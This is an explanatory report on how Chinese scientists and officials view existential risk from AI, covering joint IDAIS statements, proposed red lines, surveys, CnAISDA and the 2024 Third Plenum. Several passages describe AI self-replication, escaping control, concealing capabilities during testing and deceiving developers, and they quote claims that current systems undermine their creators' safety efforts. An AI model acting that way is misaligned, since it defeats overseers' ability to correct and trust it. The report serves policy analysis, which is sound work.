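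A system can be safe without a proof that it is. Nobody can prove that a human pilot is safe, but people fly because they have long experience of pilots. They have no such experience of machines more intelligent than themselves, so Yao's point is stronger for future systems than for present ones.

Zeng told the Security Council in 2023 that nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. In a March 2024 interview quoted by MIRI, he said a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. People build over ants even though they rarely hate them. In April 2026, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, he said scientists had no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophic risk.

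Yi Zeng is both a critic and an insider. He sits on China's national committee for the governance of AI and is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025). In February 2026 he explained to a *People's Daily* commentator why safety should come first. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose headline includes "Better slow than sorry", published excerpts in English. The editors added that the views were not necessarily theirs.

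Zeng doesn't think catastrophe is certain. In his lecture slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he calls for moving from preventing risks to "optimizing symbiosis" between people and machines. He also raises the possibility that self-evolving AI will learn to exploit human limitations for its own goals. He seems to think researchers must still work out how to achieve coexistence.

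### Losing control of simple machines

Zhang Bo helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978. In 2022 he said that experts had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are hard to explain and easy to fool. His immediate worries were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and at the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons.

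Zhang Bo has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". He sees a conflict between intelligence and control, because he thinks a machine cannot become intelligent without some freedom and initiative. If he is right, the official demands that AI be highly capable and that it always be controllable are hard to meet together. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay based mostly on Chinese-language speeches and papers, points out that Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products. He therefore has a commercial reason to emphasise such problems, but so do many others in the field, in China and elsewhere.

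### Faster shields

Huang has thought about these questions since at least 2015, when he wrote about a "superbrain" that would match or surpass the human brain. He hoped that it would be less narrow-minded than humanity and that people would overcome their physical limits and merge into its evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that nobody yet knew whether "angels or devils" were coming. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, only far faster, and he wondered what would be left for people to do.

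Huang has also imagined a future in which humans survive as guardians of the Earth while AI expands into space. Some participants in the 2023 survey might have counted this as permanent disempowerment and others as an extremely good outcome, so two experts could agree on what will happen and still give different extinction estimates.

By mid-2025 Huang was arguing for building defences faster instead of slowing AI development. He said people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. He did not withdraw his support for the pause letter, and he credited it, implausibly, with delaying GPT-5. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that his own academy has produced little safety research, so his call for better defences has had no obvious effect on its spending.

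Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has put more resources behind a similar position. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a 45-degree line on a graph. The law is hard to apply because there is no common unit for measuring safety and capability, and it sets no upper limit on capability. But his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, and in 2024 he joined Yao in calling for AI research to shift urgently towards safety.

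Xue Lan usually speaks as a scholar of public policy. Zhang Yifan reported that in a 2024 talk, Xue said AI could help with 134 of the targets under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and harm 59. Xue named data security and algorithmic discrimination among the harms. But he also co-signed a warning in *Science* about extinction. He may adapt his message to his audience, or he may think governments need the same institutions to handle both kinds of harm.

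### The doubters

In 2018, Chinese scientists were arguing about whether to pursue AGI at all. Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, wrote in the China Computer Federation's magazine that progress was coming from narrow systems and that researchers should not actively work on AGI. He was sceptical about the technology and cautious about the risk. Huang replied in the next issue that humanity would never be satisfied with a weak form of AI.

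Zeng told the Security Council that present AI systems understand nothing. He considers this a reason for alarm, though some people cite it to dismiss the danger. *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs, warns that such systems may fail in ways nobody can predict.

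Other scholars accept that extinction is conceivable but prioritize harms that people already experience. Yao and Zhang (2024), two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, argue in *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the danger depends on general or even superhuman AI, which still faces obstacles. Meanwhile, they write, AI that pursues the wrong goals has already caused problems with algorithms and employment. They recommend coordinating development with security, which is the Party's formula. At a 2024 panel reported by Tsinghua I-AIIG, the political scientist Gao Qiqi named loss of control as one of the three major risks, alongside unemployment and disorder.

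Chinese scholars also disagree about what to call the risk. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, distinguishes an "existential problem" in philosophy, an "ontological risk" in the social sciences and a "catastrophic risk" in the natural sciences. Different researchers' percentages would be hard to compare until they agree which of these they mean.

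The most thorough challenge to the extinction warnings is *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, published in September 2025 by Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua (Dong, 2025). Dong asks why, if AI really threatens everyone's survival, governments agree at conferences and then go back to competing. Dong argues that they now compete over the definition of AI risk too. A nuclear weapon's blast yield can be measured, but nobody can settle whether AI's greatest danger is mass unemployment or a takeover by machines, so each party promotes the definition that suits it. American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and the people needed to control it. Europe prefers to talk about ethics, where it has regulatory experience, and China calls safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Dong doesn't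 say which risk is greatest, and recommends letting different systems of governance compete and learn from one another.

Dong is fair enough to include China among the strategists, and concedes that a risk can be real even if people define it to their advantage, which limits the argument. An American company's interest in a warning is a reason to check it, but not proof that it is false. The original puzzle doesn't prove much either, because rivals can fail to cooperate against a danger they both understand. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons while knowing exactly what a blast yield was.

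The Chinese scientists who give the same warning are harder for Dong to explain, because they have no American company to promote. Zeng had told a Beijing seminar a year earlier that governance of AI risk is "not about countries competing for international influence", according to China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024). He said each country needs such governance because of dangers it cannot fully foresee. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a Tsinghua centre for security and strategy, wrote in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust to address AI's existential risks. Brian Wong, a philosopher in Hong Kong, makes a similar case in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), proposing joint risk assessments because a misaligned system would threaten both countries. Dong's account is more useful for understanding governments, because an official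 who thinks as Dong does will see a foreign extinction estimate partly as a bid for leadership.

### Company leaders

Chinese executives have said less than the professors. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, co-authored a recent company paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) "untrustworthy", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The remark is about how reliable these systems are now, not about superintelligence or human survival.

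Eric Xu of Huawei has wondered whether Chinese models are advanced enough to encounter the risks that American firms discuss. In March 2024, Zhang Peng, chief executive of the start-up Zhipu AI, signed a joint statement with Chinese and Western scientists on limits that AI development should not cross. Sheehan found that year that Chinese companies, unlike their American rivals, were publishing relatively little safety research, and that most Chinese safety research came from universities.

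Differences in vocabulary may hide some of the companies' concern. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that Chinese researchers are further along in recursive self-improvement than many Westerners realise, and that Westerners overlook this partly because the researchers describe it in different terms. If so, someone searching for English phrases about superintelligence will also miss some of what these researchers write about its dangers.

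In a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of people in China, but only 35% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, according to Vivian Wang of the *New York Times*, quoted in *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). Wang suggests the difference may come partly from how government and industry leaders talk about the technology. American executives have told the public for years that their product might kill everyone, while few Chinese executives have said anything similar.

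### What the expert surveys show about China

The closest thing to a Chinese extinction estimate comes from a survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. Participants who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction, compared with 5% for those who did theirs in Europe or North America. The Asia-educated group also expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the other participants did.

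The "Asia" group in these results combines people who studied in China with those who studied in India, Japan, South Korea and other countries, and the main results include no separate count for China. A good number of the group probably studied in China, because Chinese institutions publish heavily at the conferences the team used to find people to survey. But many Chinese graduates work abroad, and some may have formed their opinions about extinction there.

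The gap between 5% and 10% may also look larger than it is. People tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability, and when many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can double the median. Even so, researchers educated in Asia were, if anything, more worried when asked anonymously, which counts against the view that fear of extinction is a Western preoccupation.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, compares respondents who studied in China with those who studied in the United States. It compares their familiarity with AI safety and the priority they would give it, but not their estimates of the probability of extinction.

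### Polls of students and the public

In April 2024, Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students, about half at Tsinghua and half at Peking University. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. They compared the answers with American polls, mostly from 2022 and 2023. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published the results in *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024).

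| Question | Students at the two universities | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI for at least six months? | 35% for, 43% against | 51% to 61% for, 19% to 25% against |
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% agree | 35% in a similar poll |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% agree | 55% to 82%, depending on the poll |
| Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 44% think extinction by AI at least somewhat likely |

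In the last row, the students were asked how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", but Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement or disagreement that AI could pose an extinction-level threat. Someone can think a threat is possible without worrying about it. The American question asked directly how likely extinction was, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

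Other answers suggest less of a national difference. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also put AI last when asked a nearly identical question. When asked which AI risk concerned them most, the students chose existential risk second most often, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Some students may consider extinction unlikely but still worry about it most because it would be so bad.

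Corvino and Li acknowledge that some students may have been careful about what they said, since they had to give their WeChat IDs to receive the money. In the online discussion of *Survey*, one of the two researchers recalled that the students they met were relaxed about taking part and mostly amused by it. The questions on extinction were also less politically sensitive than those on regulation and on cooperation with the United States.

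Zeng's Center for Long-term AI in Beijing asked a Chinese sample about the pause letter. Corvino and Li report that 27.4% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. If respondents could choose only one option, these add up to about a third who wanted some kind of pause, close to the students' 35%. When the centre asked whether ethics, safety and governance rules should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, 90.81% agreed. Far more respondents supported such rules than a pause, and the official position is also roughly to control AI rather than stop it.

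Neither poll measures what Chinese experts believe about extinction. One surveyed undergraduates at an elite university, most of whom are not AI researchers, and measured whether they agreed with a statement, not how probable they thought it was. Zeng's poll, like the November 2026 survey of researchers, measured a policy preference.

In another survey, the centre questioned students and scholars in AI-related fields. It found that 76% thought "strong AI", a term covering human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable, though most did not expect it before 2050. An extinction estimate would depend partly on such forecasts, but the published summary contains no question about what would happen after strong AI was achieved.

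### Why the numbers are missing

None of the eight scientists gives a probability of extinction in the remarks described above. Huang comes closest, with a forecast date for AGI. A Chinese expert may have given a percentage in a little-noticed lecture or interview, but no such figure has become part of the international debate as Hubinger's 10% and Irving's 50% have.

Political caution could be part of the explanation. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled its view. The subject is not forbidden, since the state press prints Zeng's warnings. But a percentage might be riskier than a general warning, because readers would ask why the government was accepting that level of risk. There is no direct evidence that anyone has held back a number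 for that reason.

They may also think the probability is negligible. This is consistent with Gao's view that AGI is distant and with the Fudan researchers' views, but not with Yao's view that AGI is arriving faster than expected. The higher Asian median in the 2023 survey is also weak evidence against this explanation.

Some Chinese writers approach risk in a way that doesn't require a probability. Weng, a scholar at the Central Party School, applies "bottom-line" design to a possible AI disaster like Chernobyl in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025). Under this approach, planners set safety thresholds, prepare for the worst case and build in spare capacity. They can justify a precaution without first deciding whether the chance of the worst case is 1% or 20%.

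Habit probably matters more than any of these reasons. Researchers in the American AI industry ask one another for their "p(doom)", their personal probability of catastrophe, and Axios says leading researchers routinely debate and calculate it. A professor in Beijing who has never had to answer that question at a conference has little reason to volunteer a figure. Most of the Western numbers also exist because someone sent out a questionnaire, and researchers educated in Asia answered it with percentages like everyone else.

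## What have Chinese scientists agreed to in international dialogues?

Since October 2023, several of these Chinese scientists have signed joint texts with Western colleagues. The signatories don't give a probability of extinction in these texts either, but they ask governments to register powerful models, to shut down any system that crosses agreed limits and, in one text, to prohibit superintelligence.

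### Ditchley and the paper in *Science*

Most of the joint texts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded with Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The first took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. Tsinghua AIR, where Zhang is founding dean, reports that more than 20 scientists and governance experts attended and some signed a statement. The organisers released the statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. Several of the Chinese signatories were on their way to the summit, according to a *Financial Times* article excerpted in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an online discussion of the statement.

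The signatories from Chinese institutions were Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the full text in both languages. In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". In the Chinese version, they believe it *will* (将) pose one, and the term for existential risk (生存性风险) literally means a risk to survival. The Chinese wording is firmer, but the difference is small because a risk is only a possibility.

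The signatories wanted governments to make registration compulsory for models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would check the most advanced models. If a system crossed a "red line", its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. The signatories also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as proposed in the *Science* paper. Wu Zhaohui defended open-source AI at Bletchley the next day. Registration would not ban open release, but it is hard to see how a government could find and shut down every copy of a model that anyone can download.

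The first version of the *Science* paper, which Yao and Xue Lan helped write, appeared on 24 October 2023, the week before the Ditchley statement. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), this version covers "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

The co-authors wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt development if worrying abilities appear, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. They also proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches a given capability and relax if progress slows. Governments could adopt such rules without first agreeing on the odds of extinction or when AGI will arrive. Even someone who thinks AGI is far off, as Gao Wen did in 2024, would have little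 reason to object, because the strict rules would not apply until AI reached that capability.

### The Beijing red lines

The second IDAIS meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI as a partner. This time the Chinese signatories included Xue, Fu Ying and Huang Tiejun, as well as two people from large model developers, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

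They proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Countries that failed to enforce these limits would lose access to global markets, after an international audit.

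The line on copying is the most closely tied to losing control. The Ditchley signatories wanted people to be able to shut down a dangerous system, but this works only if they can find all its copies, and a system that copies itself could make them faster than people can find them. The Beijing signatories therefore wrote that no system should be *able* to copy itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". They also counted building a new AI of similar or greater ability as a breach.

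Because the Beijing rule concerns ability, a model could break it without copying itself. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the Beijing statement, describes a weaker rule against "engaging in unauthorized self-replication". That rule applies only after a model has copied itself, when it may be too late. But the Beijing rule may forbid too much. Any AI that can operate a computer can easily copy files, so on a literal reading many useful systems would break the rule unless their developers kept the model's own files out of its reach.

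Under the Beijing statement, developers would have to show that their models can't cross the red line, through experiments, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Regulators would know from registration which models exist. The signatories did not design a test, but an obvious one would be to give a model its own files, access to a second computer and a goal that copying itself would help it achieve, then see whether a working copy starts up. A working copy would show that the model has the ability, but a failure would be weaker evidence, because the testers may have set the task badly or the model may have concealed what it can do. The risk of concealment is part of the reason for the red line on deception. The statement gives no method for finding a copy that has already escaped onto a rented server.

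Self-improvement is even harder to test for, because it can happen gradually and with people involved. If an AI writes the code for its successor and an engineer approves the training run, it is unclear whether the engineer has given enough "assistance". The signatories also didn't specify whether one approval could cover a thousand copies, how to measure "similar" ability, or who would decide that a breach had occurred. They acknowledged that researchers still had to make the lines testable.

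That work was still unfinished two years later. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on expert discussions that covered seven areas for red lines, including loss of control. The specific lines had "notable support" among the participants, but not their full agreement.

### From Venice to London

At its third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the group worked on how governments could know that an AI system is safe. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), as did Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI. They warned that loss of control or malicious use could lead to "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity".

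The IDAIS signatories wanted each country to have an authority that could respond to AI disasters, and an international body to coordinate these authorities. They wanted governments to set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model comes close to a red line. A developer whose model passed one would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe. This is the closest the signatories came to asking for a probability, though it would be the developer's estimate of the chance that one particular system fails. They also called for research into ways for states to check one another's claims about safety, since the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to take each other's word.

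At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the signatories wrote that some existing AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They asked for compulsory safety testing, monitoring after release, and red lines that an international body could verify. The Chinese signatories again included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Fu, joined by Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the model developer StepFun. Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory was a partner, took part but is not on the published list of signatories, although two of the laboratory's researchers are.

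In London in April 2026, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement mainly about people misusing AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives it in full. The signatories expected that, within a year, criminals and other groups with few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. They thought biological attacks would follow more slowly. Loss of control comes up once, near the end, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead".

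They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability at which an AI model would have to be tested and its release delayed, and to put this in a "legal compact" because voluntary promises were not enough. They also wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material. In English, they put the stakes at "trillions of dollars and millions of lives". The official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, probably by mistake. Either loss would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it.

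The scientists may still have been worried about control when the subject changed. Cyberattacks had become urgent, and terrorists with AI threaten both the United States and China, which makes them an easier subject for cooperation. Xue, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen were also on the steering committee for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). It came out of a meeting that May and was meant to encourage investment in safety research so that the research keeps up with AI's capabilities.

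### Red lines, a prohibition and a senator

Two wider appeals came out in autumn 2025. One, the Call for AI Red Lines, which Zeng Yi supported, appeared in September, just before world leaders gathered at the UN. The French AI safety group CeSIA, the Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI organised it, according to The Verge Today. The signatories warned of "unprecedented dangers", including engineered pandemics and the loss of meaningful human control. They wanted binding international rules by the end of 2026, which CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* contrasts with companies' earlier voluntary pledges. They left governments to choose the red lines.

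In October the Future of Life Institute published its statement on superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The preamble lists human extinction among its concerns. Xue and Zeng both signed, as Zeng later confirmed. This is the strongest demand in this group of texts. The prohibition has no fixed end date, unlike the six-month pause that Zeng and Huang supported in 2023.

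Zeng and Xue explained their views by video from China at a panel on AI's existential risks that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports. The panel produced no joint text, but the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a rare exchange about a numerical estimate.

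Sanders asked whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, or Yao when he spoke of "existential risks". Zeng answered, "Well, I should agree," and explained why he wanted to stop superintelligence. He evidently meant that he agreed with the warnings, which is close to endorsing an extinction estimate. But he neither repeated Hinton's figure nor offered his own, and he may have been agreeing mainly with Yao, who had not given one.

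Zeng also said that nobody may ever prove an AI system completely safe, citing the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of mathematical proof. Their theorems show that no single method can settle every case, but they don't rule out a proof about a particular program. The Beijing statement, which Zeng signed, lists mathematical proofs as one way developers could show that a model is safe. He argues more convincingly that the practical aim should be to make AI as safe as possible before making it more powerful.

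Xue was more diplomatic when Sanders asked what China does about the risks. He replied that it tries to balance innovation and safety, and avoids heavy punishment except where there is clear danger to the public interest. This is the development-security approach, which he was describing on a panel about extinction. He had supported a prohibition six months earlier. He blamed the weakness of international efforts on uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and geopolitics. His institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, published its own version of the answers as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), in which he proposes that China and the United States work together on safety standards, safety technology and "protocols for emergencies".

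Tsinghua I-AIIG's news report *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) says all four panellists agreed that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome and not distant science fiction. The reception in Washington was less friendly. Pekingnology quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

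### How the scientists got an institute

At home, the same people had been trying to set up a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues trace the idea to a conference at the Beijing Academy of AI in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to a suggestion from the American physicist Max Tegmark. That summer the Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some took as encouragement. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In September Zeng showed a slide at the UN with a name very close to the eventual winner's Chinese name.

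The result was CnAISDA, which launched in Paris in February 2025. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, hosted the launch. MIRI names Xue, Zeng and Yao among CnAISDA's leaders. Fu Ying has been its most visible advocate, although Singer and colleagues did not find her on its website.

CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, with a postal address and telephone number at Tsinghua. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute, by contrast, began with £50 million a year and now has more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA also had no evident power to delay a model's release or make a company follow a standard. Fu has said that it was "established with government support", but has not said which part of the government supported it. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it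 in Chinese, and its website was available only in English.

The document CnAISDA presented in Paris is the best evidence that ideas from the dialogues spread beyond them. The Beijing signatories had wanted governments to have "visibility into the most advanced AI" and the means to stop the "distribution and operation of dangerous models". CnAISDA's members called for the world to know about the most advanced systems and be able to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models", and where the English has "proliferation", the Chinese version has the word for "distribution" (分发). They also asked for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds", an idea from Venice, for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

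An association with government support had therefore used the word "existential", which Chinese officials avoided in 2023. The Chinese version also uses the word (生存性), but it asks only for "early warning" (预警) of such systems and does not mention thresholds. Early warning commits a government to much less than a threshold, which fixes in advance the point at which it must act.

### A small group with access to the state

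The dialogues may show only what a few internationally minded people think. Yao signed all five IDAIS statements, Xue and Fu signed three each, and many of the other Chinese signatories were from Tsinghua. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent signed any of the first four statements. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the group, say it represents a minority position in a policy debate that is mostly about development and competitiveness. People who already agree about the danger are also more likely to accept an invitation to discuss it.

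The reply is that several members of this minority have official roles or close ties to the state.

| Person | Joint texts | Tie to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | IDAIS Beijing, Venice and Shanghai; *Science* paper; superintelligence statement | Has chaired the science ministry's AI governance committee; advises the State Council, China's cabinet |
| Zeng Yi | IDAIS Ditchley, Beijing and Venice; red-lines call; superintelligence statement | Member of the same committee |
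| Fu Ying | IDAIS Beijing, Venice and Shanghai | Former vice foreign minister |
| Andrew Yao | All five IDAIS statements; *Science* paper | Xi praised his scientific work in a public letter |
| Wei Kai | IDAIS Shanghai | Heads the AI institute of a research academy under the industry ministry |

Wei is the least known of the five, but his signature may be the most significant. His academy tests AI models, and he chairs a working group in the industry alliance that obtained voluntary safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies. Hu Naying, a colleague at the academy, also signed in Shanghai. Unlike retired diplomats and university deans, both work for a body that a ministry relies on for technical advice.

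The government may also have chosen Zeng, one of the group, to represent it on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, after he had warned the Security Council of extinction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries each nominated a member of the panel. Zeng sat on the panel for the previous edition, and the 2026 edition again lists him as a contributor.

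After the Beijing meeting, the scientists also met senior Chinese officials in person to present the red lines and discuss existential risk. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). But this is the organisers' account, which does not name or quote any official, and expressing enthusiasm for a proposal does not commit an official to supporting it. The *Financial Times*, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". A similar meeting followed in Shanghai.

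Xue's committee had already shown what access can achieve when Xi endorsed nearly the same wording as its 2021 norms on human control. Those norms preceded the first IDAIS dialogue by two years, so the demand for control did not originate with IDAIS. IDAIS's newer proposals, such as compulsory safety cases and a ban on superintelligence, would cost Chinese companies far more than the norms did, and are a much harder test of its influence.

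## What did the 2024 Third Plenum decide about AI safety?

In July 2024 the Central Committee of the Communist Party called for a system to oversee the safety of AI. The clause was twelve Chinese characters long and did not specify which dangers the system should address or which ministry should act. Several analysts took it as the best evidence yet that warnings like Yao's and Xue's had reached the top of the Party. Less than four weeks later, the head of China's internet regulator explained the safety part of the decision with examples such as leaked personal data and false information.

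### The clause and its neighbours

The plenum met from 15 to 18 July and adopted a resolution of 60 articles. Article 51 includes the phrase 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which the official English version, carried by Xinhua, translates as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." His stricter-sounding wording has some basis, because *jianguan* (监管), the word behind "oversight", is the ordinary term for what a bank or drug regulator does.

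The official English translation renders *anquan* as "safety", whereas some earlier official translations used "security", as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) points out. The first page of the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) credits the translation to the Party's own Institute of Party History and Literature. The translators there presumably know what "AI safety" suggests to foreigners, so their choice is some evidence of what the Party meant. But Chinese officials work from the Chinese text, where *anquan* could still mean either.

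Article 51 is in the resolution's national security section, under the heading "public security governance". The term refers here more to protecting the public from accidents and disasters than to policing, which comes in the next article. Article 51 covers emergency response and disaster relief, then workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety and biosecurity, and ends with a sentence on cybersecurity and AI.

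AI comes up in three other places, which Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, sets out in both languages.

| Subject of the passage | What the Committee wants to do |
|---|---|
| Strategic industries | Improve (完善) the policy and governance systems that promote AI and seven other industries |
| Cyberspace and public opinion | Improve (完善) the mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI |
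| Belt and Road cooperation | Develop international platforms for cooperation on AI, energy, tax and other fields |
| Public security | Institute (建立) oversight systems for AI safety |

### From a clause to a rule

A plenum resolution sets out what the Party and state should work on. In *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee*, Xi explained to the plenum, on behalf of the Politburo, how the 2024 resolution was drafted. Tang Fangyu of the Party's Central Policy Research Office told a press conference that the resolution contains more than 300 reform measures, all concerning systems, mechanisms or institutions. They are due to be completed by 2029. Bit Wise calls the resolution "aspirational" because it sets priorities and leaves specific targets to others.

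Under Article 60, departments and regions must set tasks, timelines and priorities, and a competent department must take charge of each reform. The leadership then inspects the results. In practice a department uses the powers it already has, such as issuing rules, commissioning technical standards or helping to draft a law. China also has a long tradition of trying policies locally before adopting them nationwide, according to Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*.

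The Committee did not name a department to carry out the AI clause, and Sheehan wrote in August 2024 that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance. In early 2025, Concordia AI was still confident that the government would "certainly" implement the clause, though Concordia could not say how.

### The study guide

After a plenum, Party publishers issue books to teach officials how to understand its decisions. Xinhua's *CPC plenum documents, study guides released* (2024) announced five such books on 24 July. A Party guide of a hundred questions and answers has a separate entry on AI safety. Part of the guide is available in English as CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*.

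Question 97 is why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety. The compilers give three reasons: AI is developing quickly, "high-quality development" requires regulation, and China wants to take part in and lead global AI governance. Under the second, they tell officials to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and to "abandon the pursuit of extensive growth at the expense of safety".

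The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) translated "extensive growth" as "uninhibited growth", which makes the passage sound like a call to slow AI down. The Chinese word, *cufang* (粗放), is a stock term in economic policy for wasteful growth that comes from using more land, labour and capital instead of using them better. The passage does concern AI specifically, since the sentence begins with the use of AI to promote development. But the compilers' alternative is "development and governance at the same time", which means addressing the risks without pausing development. This is the development-security framing, with more weight on security than in the old saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat.

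The harms named in the entry are to employment, law and ethics, privacy, and the norms of international relations. The compilers do not mention human extinction or survival, or describe AI escaping control, although they repeat the standard demand that AI be "safe, reliable, and controllable". They warn of "unpredictable" risks and write that AI is "tied to the destiny of all mankind", but the word for "destiny" is *mingyun*, the same broad word as in Xi's 2023 Initiative. They cite the Bletchley summit as a sign that other countries take AI safety seriously, but leave out the Declaration's word "catastrophic".

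The guide's entry is authoritative guidance for officials, but it would be risky to quote it as Xi's own view because accounts differ on who produced the guide. The Economist reported that Xi "is said to have personally edited" it, and Ng said that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee had co-edited the official study materials. CSIS credits teams at two publishing houses, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, and does not mention Xi. Several books came out after the plenum, so the claim about Xi may refer to a different one.

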